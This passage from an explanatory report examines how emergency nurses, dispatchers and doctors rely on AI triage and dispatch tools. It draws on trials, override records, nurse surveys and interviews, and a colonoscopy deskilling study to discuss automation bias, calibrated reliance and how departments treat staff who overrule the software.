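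The Copenhagen and Swedish dispatchers and the Maastricht doctors all worked with models that outperformed them on at least one measure. They responded to the advice very differently, and they received it in very different circumstances.

| | Copenhagen | Sweden | Maastricht |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the advice appeared | Unrequested, during the call | On request, before the decision | After the doctor had made a plan |
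| What following it involved | An extra ambulance response and a doctor | Sending the same ambulance to a different patient | No specified action |
| How often it was wrong | 82% of alerts | 28% of recommendations | Not applicable (a risk score) |
| Effect on staff | No clear change | Agreement rose from 54% to 81% | 1 plan in 644 changed |

None of the trials varied the share of false alarms, so none can show how much false alarms contributed to the Danish result. They are an obvious explanation, because people who have learned that four in five alerts are false would be expected to discount the true ones too. The Maastricht doctors, however, received no alarms and still disregarded the score. In Sweden, a false alarm in the usual sense was impossible, because the ambulance had to go to somebody and a wrong recommendation did not use up an extra one.

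Too many alerts can also wear down attention, but this was probably not the problem in Copenhagen, where the whole centre saw about five of the model's alerts a day. Hospital doctors can receive far more. In *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care*, a trial of non-AI alerts, doctors who received one of the study's alerts also received a median of 28 unrelated ones that day. The study's alerts, which invited doctors to enrol a patient in the trial, appeared 1,191 times and led to 23 enrolments.

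An unrequested alert can still change what emergency staff do. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial in a Thai emergency department in which a machine-learning model warned staff about possible sepsis. With the alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. A sepsis alert points to a clear next step, and an unnecessary dose of antibiotics may seem less serious than an unnecessary ambulance. Like the main result from Copenhagen, these percentages cover only patients who had the condition, so they do not measure how many others received antibiotics because of a false alert.

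### What no trial has yet tested

Randomised trials in live emergency care remain scarce. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, searched for studies of AI in ambulance dispatch up to August 2026 and found 18. Two were randomised trials, and judging by their descriptions, these are the Copenhagen and Swedish trials. Lee and colleagues rate one as having a high risk of bias and the other as raising some concerns. Another 11 studies developed new models, but none checked whether the model's predicted probabilities were accurate. A dispatch system that used these probabilities to decide when to defer would therefore be relying on untested figures.

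Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, found that 8 of 20 evaluations had tested a system live or prospectively, though their search ended in February 2025. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence–Based Nursing Interventions for Chronic Illness Care* cites a 2025 review by Yi and colleagues that counted five randomised trials of AI triage among studies from 2017 to 2023. Such studies do not always examine how staff responded. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* notes that one study of a voice-operated system did not formally assess whether nurses accepted it.

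A newer trial, PRECISE, began in six American emergency departments in June 2024. It uses a model to sort patients with sepsis into subtypes and suggests a different intravenous fluid to the clinician (Morrison, Overley and colleagues, 2026, *Development to implementation to evaluation*). The trial concerns treatment and does not affect who is seen first.

No trial in live emergency care appears to have tested a system that defers, and none planted errors. Only MADLAD tracked reliance over time, and it measured how often staff complied but not whether they became better at choosing when to comply.

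The Swedish set-up could test deferral with few changes. When the model's confidence was low, the server would randomly show either the orange mark or the words "no recommendation". But detecting a difference of five percentage points in correct choices would take about 1,400 low-confidence situations for each version, and the two centres would need about ten years to reach that number at the rate they were recruiting by the end of the trial. A larger group of dispatch centres could do it much sooner.

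## Triage tools in routine use and the accounts of staff

Some hospitals have used AI triage tools routinely for several years, so their nurses have had far longer to learn how a tool behaves than the participants in any experiment. But the hospitals did not choose at random which patients the tool would assess, which makes its effect hard to separate from the effects of other changes at the same time.

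### Three emergency departments, before and after

The main study of this kind is *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, which Andrew Taylor and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. It covers 174,648 visits to three American emergency departments in one health system, during the 180 days before and the 180 days after each department introduced a tool.

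The tool described in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) uses a patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, known illnesses and means of arrival to estimate the risk of critical illness (death in hospital or admission to intensive care), emergency surgery and hospital admission. If the risk of critical illness or surgery passes a threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise it recommends level 3, 4 or 5, depending on the chance of admission. The recommendation appears within seconds, with short reasons in plain language, and the nurse can choose another level.

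Before the tool was introduced, nurses assigned a high-urgency level to 78.8% of the patients who turned out to need critical care. Afterwards they did so for 83.1%, so the share they missed fell by about a fifth. The share did not change significantly for patients who needed emergency surgery.

The shares that Levin and colleagues report show that nurses called fewer people urgent, so calling more people urgent cannot explain why they caught more critically ill patients. The first row is the share left after subtracting the other two from 100%.

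| Triage level | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |

This makes it more plausible that the sorting really improved. It also means many more patients went into the least urgent levels, where departments often treat people quickly without giving them a bed. According to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article about the study, Taylor and colleagues did not follow patients after they left the department. The results would therefore not show whether any low-urgency patients went home with an illness that a longer visit would have revealed.

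The timing of the comparison is also a problem. The three departments introduced the tool between May 2021 and April 2023. If the first did so in May 2021 and the last in April 2023, the comparison in both was between a winter half-year without the tool and a summer half-year with it, and the earlier winter fell in the middle of the pandemic. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that seasonal trends could have affected their results. With fewer respiratory infections and a shorter queue, staff might well recognise more of their sickest patients even without the tool.

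Some of the reported benefits are also rather large for a change in triage levels. The news article reports that high-urgency patients went to critical care more than two hours sooner. A correct triage level gets a patient to a doctor sooner, but it cannot free a bed in intensive care. The median stay for all patients fell by a more modest 19 minutes, of which Levin and colleagues attribute 15.6 to the tool after adjusting for other differences.

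Taylor has received research funding from Beckman Coulter, a diagnostics company that belongs to the Danaher Corporation. Another Danaher company, Radiometer, sells the tool. Jeremiah Hinson, one of Taylor's co-authors, now works for Danaher and is entitled to royalties from the technology. These ties are a good reason to want a replication by people with no stake in the product, though they don't make the figures wrong.

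### Why nurses who agreed with the tool did better

Taylor and colleagues also divided the nurses by how often they agreed with the tool. Nurses with high agreement rates generally outperformed the tool alone, while those with low rates did worse than it. These results don't show that nurses should agree with the tool more often.

In a simplified case, each patient is either urgent or not, and the tool is right 80% of the time. One nurse is right 90% of the time and another 60%. Neither looks at the screen, and their errors are independent of the tool's. The better nurse will agree with the tool on 74% of patients (both right on 72%, both wrong on 2%), and the weaker nurse on 56%. Sorting the nurses by agreement would reproduce Taylor's result, with the high-agreement nurse more accurate than the tool and the low-agreement nurse less accurate, although the tool influenced neither.

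Taylor and colleagues recognise this possibility and suggest that the high-agreement nurses may have started with better clinical judgement, which helped them decide when to follow the tool. This suggestion combines two explanations with different practical consequences. The tool may have added little to the nurses' work if their judgement was simply better. But if they followed good recommendations and rejected bad ones, they were doing what calibrated reliance requires, and a department might be able to teach that.

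Nurses who were more accurate overall than the tool cannot have accepted all its recommendations, because they would then have scored exactly the same. They must have been right more often than the tool on the patients where they overruled it. It is easier to beat the tool at finding critically ill patients, since a nurse could do that by moving many patients to a higher urgency level and none to a lower one.

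The two groups may also have seen different patients. A nurse who mostly works quiet mornings will see a larger share of straightforward cases, which nurse and tool both tend to get right. Comparing each group's results with the tool's results for the same patients reduces this problem, but nurses can still notice more about some patients than about others.

Finally, agreement includes cases where the nurse and the tool are both wrong. These shared errors cannot explain why a group beat the tool, but they can hide harm, because a nurse who abandoned a correct level for the tool's wrong one would count as agreeing. Shared errors are quite likely with this tool because its designers deliberately chose as inputs "the exact same pieces of information" that triage nurses already gather, as Hinson explains in *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy*.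 For the 71-year-old woman whose heart attack causes only nausea and exhaustion, the nurse and the tool would both start from a heart rate of 88 and a vague complaint.

Override records could separate these explanations if they also included the nurse's first choice and an independent judgement of the correct level.

| Explanation | What to look for in the records |
|---|---|
| Nurses agreed selectively | They changed their first choice more often when the tool was right than when it was wrong |
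| They were better nurses already | The same nurses were more accurate in the 180 days before the tool |
| They saw easier patients | The gap shrinks among similar patients on similar shifts |
| They shared the tool's errors | Nurse and tool agree on a level that the independent judge rejects, and the first choice reveals whether the tool caused it |

Checking whether they were already better nurses would require no new data collection, provided the old triage records identify the nurse. This would be the easiest way to learn more from the study.

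### What existing override records show

Hospitals kept records of nurses overruling triage software long before they used AI, because many departments run an ordinary triage scale on a computer. The nurse enters the findings, the program applies fixed rules, and the nurse can change the result.

Physician's Weekly summarises a study of one such program, based on the five-level Canadian scale, at a large hospital. Nurses changed the level the computer assigned to 19,566 of 229,744 patients (8.5%), usually to a more urgent one. Among the patients whose level changed, those the nurses placed in levels 1 and 2 were at least as likely to die, be admitted or need an intensive-care consultation as those the computer had placed there. Those the nurses placed in levels 4 and 5 had fewer of these outcomes than those the computer had placed there, so the nurses had evidently noticed something the rules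 missed.

Some of that difference could come from the triage level itself, since a doctor may be more willing to admit a patient marked as urgent. However, a Dutch study of telephone triage, *Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack*, suggests the same conclusion. It compared a decision-support program's urgency ratings with callers' final diagnoses. The program performed poorly to moderately, and nurses seemed to make triage safer by overruling it, without sending unnecessary help more often.

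An overall override rate doesn't show whether nurses are making triage safer or just shortening the urgent queue, because it counts upward and downward changes together. In *Manchester triage system in paediatric emergency care*, nurses overruled 1,714 of 16,735 ratings, or 10%. They rejected about one in five "very urgent" ratings, nearly always to lower the child's urgency. When they changed a "standard" rating, they raised the urgency 96% of the time. The published counts imply roughly 815 changes in each direction.

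All these records also omit the cases that matter most for automation bias, those in which nurses accepted a wrong level. The Canadian nurses left 210,178 levels unchanged, and some of those were presumably wrong. Override records include only the errors that nurses caught and perhaps some that they introduced.

The way software records overrides may affect how often nurses overrule it. According to Niagara Health's *Triage and ECTAS*, a guide for staff at an Ontario hospital group, a nurse who changes the calculated score has to give a reason. These reasons are valuable to whoever reviews the records, but a nurse who accepts the score doesn't have to give one, so agreeing is always slightly quicker than disagreeing. Also asking for a reason in a random sample of agreements would remove some of that imbalance, and might occasionally show that a nurse had accepted the score without a reason.

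### What nurses in Shanghai report

*Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* (Jiang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nurses at nine emergency departments in Shanghai that all used the same AI triage system. The system takes vital signs from the hospital's computers, analyses the patient's complaint, and recommends one of four triage levels. The nurse makes the final decision. Of 196 eligible nurses, 162 gave usable answers, and all of them had used the system for at least three months.

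The researchers wanted to know what makes nurses willing to keep using such a system. Nurses had a better opinion of it if it suited their work, if they could understand its reasons, and if they felt psychologically safe, meaning free to question the system or report a problem without fear of blame. With the other two factors held constant, a nurse who scored one standard deviation higher on psychological safety scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on attitude to the system, a fairly strong association. The corresponding figures were 0.48 for suitability to the work and 0.39 for understandable reasons.

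Nurses who liked the system generally intended to keep using it. Worries about clinical mistakes and legal responsibility seemed to weaken that link slightly, but the estimate is uncertain. Its p-value was 0.039, yet its 95% confidence interval included zero, and Jiang and colleagues treat it as tentative.

Intention to use a system is a poor measure of calibrated reliance. A frightened nurse might use the system for every patient and never overrule it, while one who feels safe might overrule it several times a shift. Judged by use alone, the frightened nurse could look more successful. Jiang and colleagues include freedom to override in their definition of psychological safety, but they describe the questionnaire items as covering using the system, asking questions and reporting concerns. They had no system logs, override rates or patient data, and recommend that future studies collect them.

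Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 nurses at two other Shanghai hospitals for *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*. Ten of them had used an AI triage system. They liked its speed and consistency, and some thought it reduced mistakes caused by tiredness. Their complaints were often practical. One nurse described a series of windows popping up during a single patient's assessment, and five or six people were waiting by the time it ended.

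Many nurses were unsure about their role. One asked, "Should I take the lead or should AI take the lead?" Those who had used a system knew they could change the triage level it assigned, but did not know how far that authority went. Another nurse wondered who would be responsible if staff strictly followed the system's prompts and a patient was treated too late. That nurse's hospital had provided no training and apparently had no system yet, so the concern was hypothetical.

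Mao and colleagues suggest that junior nurses tend to follow the AI on complicated patients because they lack experience, while senior nurses hesitate to change the triage level it assigns because they fear a dispute. If so, both groups would have the same high agreement rate despite their very different abilities, and the senior nurses' good judgement would be wasted. The interviews make this explanation plausible, but it is an interpretation that the published quotations don't directly support. Head nurses helped recruit the participants, so the participants may have been careful about what they said.

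Self-reports like these are good evidence of what staff believe and fear, whether nurses know the rules on overruling a system, and whether its screens slow them down. They cannot establish how often nurses follow wrong advice, because a nurse who accepts a wrong triage level usually thinks it is right. Even people who notice an AI's errors may follow them. Most of Vicente and Matute's volunteers noticed the AI's mistakes and still followed about a third of them.

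Staff can nonetheless judge a tool correctly before anyone has measured its performance. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a chest sensor that a California hospital tested on a cancer ward in 2023. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, found its alerts vague and felt that managers saw nurses who asked questions as resistant to technology. After a pilot of about a year, the hospital decided not to adopt the sensor because it had no clear advantage over the existing monitors.

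### When overruling the software is difficult

A nurse needs time and permission to overrule a system, and some nurses report having neither. In a 2024 survey by the union National Nurses United, 40% of nurses whose workplaces used automated predictions of outcomes, complications or discharge needs could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement, according to Advisory Board (2024). Of all respondents, 60% did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. Nurses who answer a union's survey on AI may be more critical of it than most, and the scores were not triage levels. Still, nurses who cannot change a score cannot calibrate their reliance on it, however well they understand its faults.

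In November 2026, the AI Now Institute published *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a broader account of such conditions. Wells and Park drew on focus groups with nurses and concluded that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes a mistake. The report opens with a fictional nurse, based on several real accounts, who spends a week looking for someone with the power to override the scheduling software.

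The real complaints about scheduling are more useful as evidence. According to the Chinese news service Gelonghui (2026), nurses told AI Now that a scheduling program called Timpani had given them six shifts in a row, ignored leave requests and once left an intensive-care unit badly short of staff. Timpani is not a triage tool, but a shortage of nurses affects how those on shift use their other systems. A nurse with twenty people in the waiting room has less time to check a doubtful recommendation, and accepting it is quicker.

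AI Now campaigns on these issues as well as studying them. Katie Wells, who co-wrote the report, had earlier described healthcare as "ground zero for AI companies" in *Expanding our AI and Healthcare Portfolio* (2026). The report concentrates on scheduling, patient monitoring and record-keeping, and focus groups cannot establish how common a problem is. It is best read as a list of things that can go wrong, which a hospital could check for in its own departments.

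Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse quoted by Scientific American, estimates that about half of the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy still requires staff to assess the patient each time, which takes them away from patients already known to be at high risk. Mitchell's employer, Kaiser Permanente, replied that it tests and monitors these systems rigorously and that decisions remain with the care team.

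Blame can distort reliance even if a nurse knows exactly how accurate the system is. Suppose a nurse and the system disagree, and one of them is right. If the department would blame the nurse three times as severely for wrongly overruling the system as for wrongly following it, a nurse trying to avoid blame would follow it whenever it had more than a 25% chance of being right. If the department would instead blame wrongly following the system three times as severely, the nurse would follow it only if it had more than a 75% chance of being right. Better training or a clearer display of confidence would not change either threshold, because the nurse already knows how accurate the system is.

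Before introducing a triage tool called KATE, managers at UMass Memorial Health, a hospital group in Massachusetts, met the nurses' union and promised that nurses would have the final say and would not get into trouble for overriding the tool. Ken Shanahan, the group's senior director of emergency medicine, gives this account in TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage*. He also reports that triage accuracy rose from about 55% to between 65% and 70%, though the article does not define accuracy. If the hospital scored nurses against the triage levels KATE assigned, the increase would only mean that nurses agreed with KATE more often.

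Shanahan describes a nurse who disagreed with KATE about how ill a patient was. About 20 minutes later the patient had a seizure, the nurse regretted the decision, and the staff "were definitely sold at that point." One memorable case convinced staff who had little other feedback, even though KATE may have had no information that pointed to a seizure and the nurses would rarely have learned about patients it had rated too urgent.

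### Losing the skill to work without AI

If routine use of AI weakens nurses' unaided judgement, the loss will show up first on the patients on whom a system defers.

The main evidence that clinicians can lose skill in this way comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues. They studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to spot growths. From then on, the date of the appointment determined whether the doctor used AI, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before the change with those from the three months after.

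| | Examinations | Share in which doctors found a precancerous growth |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex. One plausible explanation is that doctors who get used to seeing a box around each growth search less carefully without one.

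But the number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried or more tired. Trials have generally found that AI raises detection, yet these doctors found fewer growths with AI than they had found without it a few months earlier. Either their skill had fallen so far that AI could only partly make up for it, or something about the patients or the workload had changed. Three months also seems a short time for doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill. They may instead have lost a habit of attention, which might quickly return.

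Triage may be less vulnerable than colonoscopy. A nurse still has to question the patient and take vital signs before the software can recommend anything, and so practices part of the skill every day. The last step, in which the nurse weighs the findings and chooses a level, is most at risk. At the rate in the earlier Fribourg example, a nurse would take that step alone only about 100 times a year. Those patients would be unusually difficult, and the nurse would often not find out what happened to them.

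In the earlier worked example, which used invented costs, clinicians caught 80% of urgent patients after a deferral, and deferral was worthwhile when the probability of urgency was between 4.9% and 20.7%. The Polish doctors' unaided detection rate fell by about a fifth. If nurses' detection rate fell by the same proportion, they would catch about 63% of urgent patients, and deferral would be worthwhile only between about 6% and 13%. A designer who used records from before the system arrived would set the wider range, and the system would defer many patients to nurses when it would be safer to escalate them automatically.

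### Why incident reports do not settle the question

Aviation investigators have examined individual accidents for signs that crews relied too much on automation, but no published investigation appears to have attributed a triage error to automation bias. This is only weak evidence that such errors are rare, because they would be very hard to recognise even if they were common.

An investigation normally begins when somebody notices harm. Most patients who wait too long recover anyway, so nobody has a reason to review their triage level. When a patient does deteriorate, the file contains the level the nurse chose and perhaps the same level from the software. An investigator could easily take these for two independent opinions and conclude that nobody could have foreseen the deterioration.

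Even a careful investigator could rarely be confident that automation bias caused a particular error. If bad advice raises clinicians' errors from 20 to about 25 in every 100 cases, as in the earlier example from older research, only about 5 of those 25 errors are due to the advice, and they look like the other 20. Automation bias of this size is visible in a comparison of hundreds of patients, but an investigator who blamed it for any one error would probably be wrong.

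UMass Memorial recorded fewer risk reports about triage after it introduced KATE alongside other improvements. Its nurses may have made fewer mistakes, but staff may also be less likely to question a triage level that both a colleague and a computer have endorsed. Nurses who fear blame also have a reason not to report their own errors.

The closest thing to a published case is a near miss that Scientific American describes, based on the account of Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada. An elderly woman arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis. The charge nurse supervising the shift told Hart to take the patient to a room at once and start intravenous fluids, as the sepsis protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone and warned that her failing kidneys could not cope with the fluid,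 which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the instruction because of the alert. Hart refused, and a doctor who overheard the argument instead ordered a drug to raise the patient's blood pressure.

The alert may have been correct. The patient clearly needed urgent care, though the article does not report whether she had sepsis. The error was in responding to the alert with a standard treatment that was unsafe for her, and the person who relied on the alert was not the person at the bedside. A record of whether "the nurse" followed the software would not capture these details. The hospital declined to comment on the case, and an investigation might have produced a different account.

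The story became public because Hart refused to give the fluids. If he had given them and the woman had died of respiratory failure, her notes would have shown a very sick patient, a prompt sepsis alert, and staff who followed the protocol.
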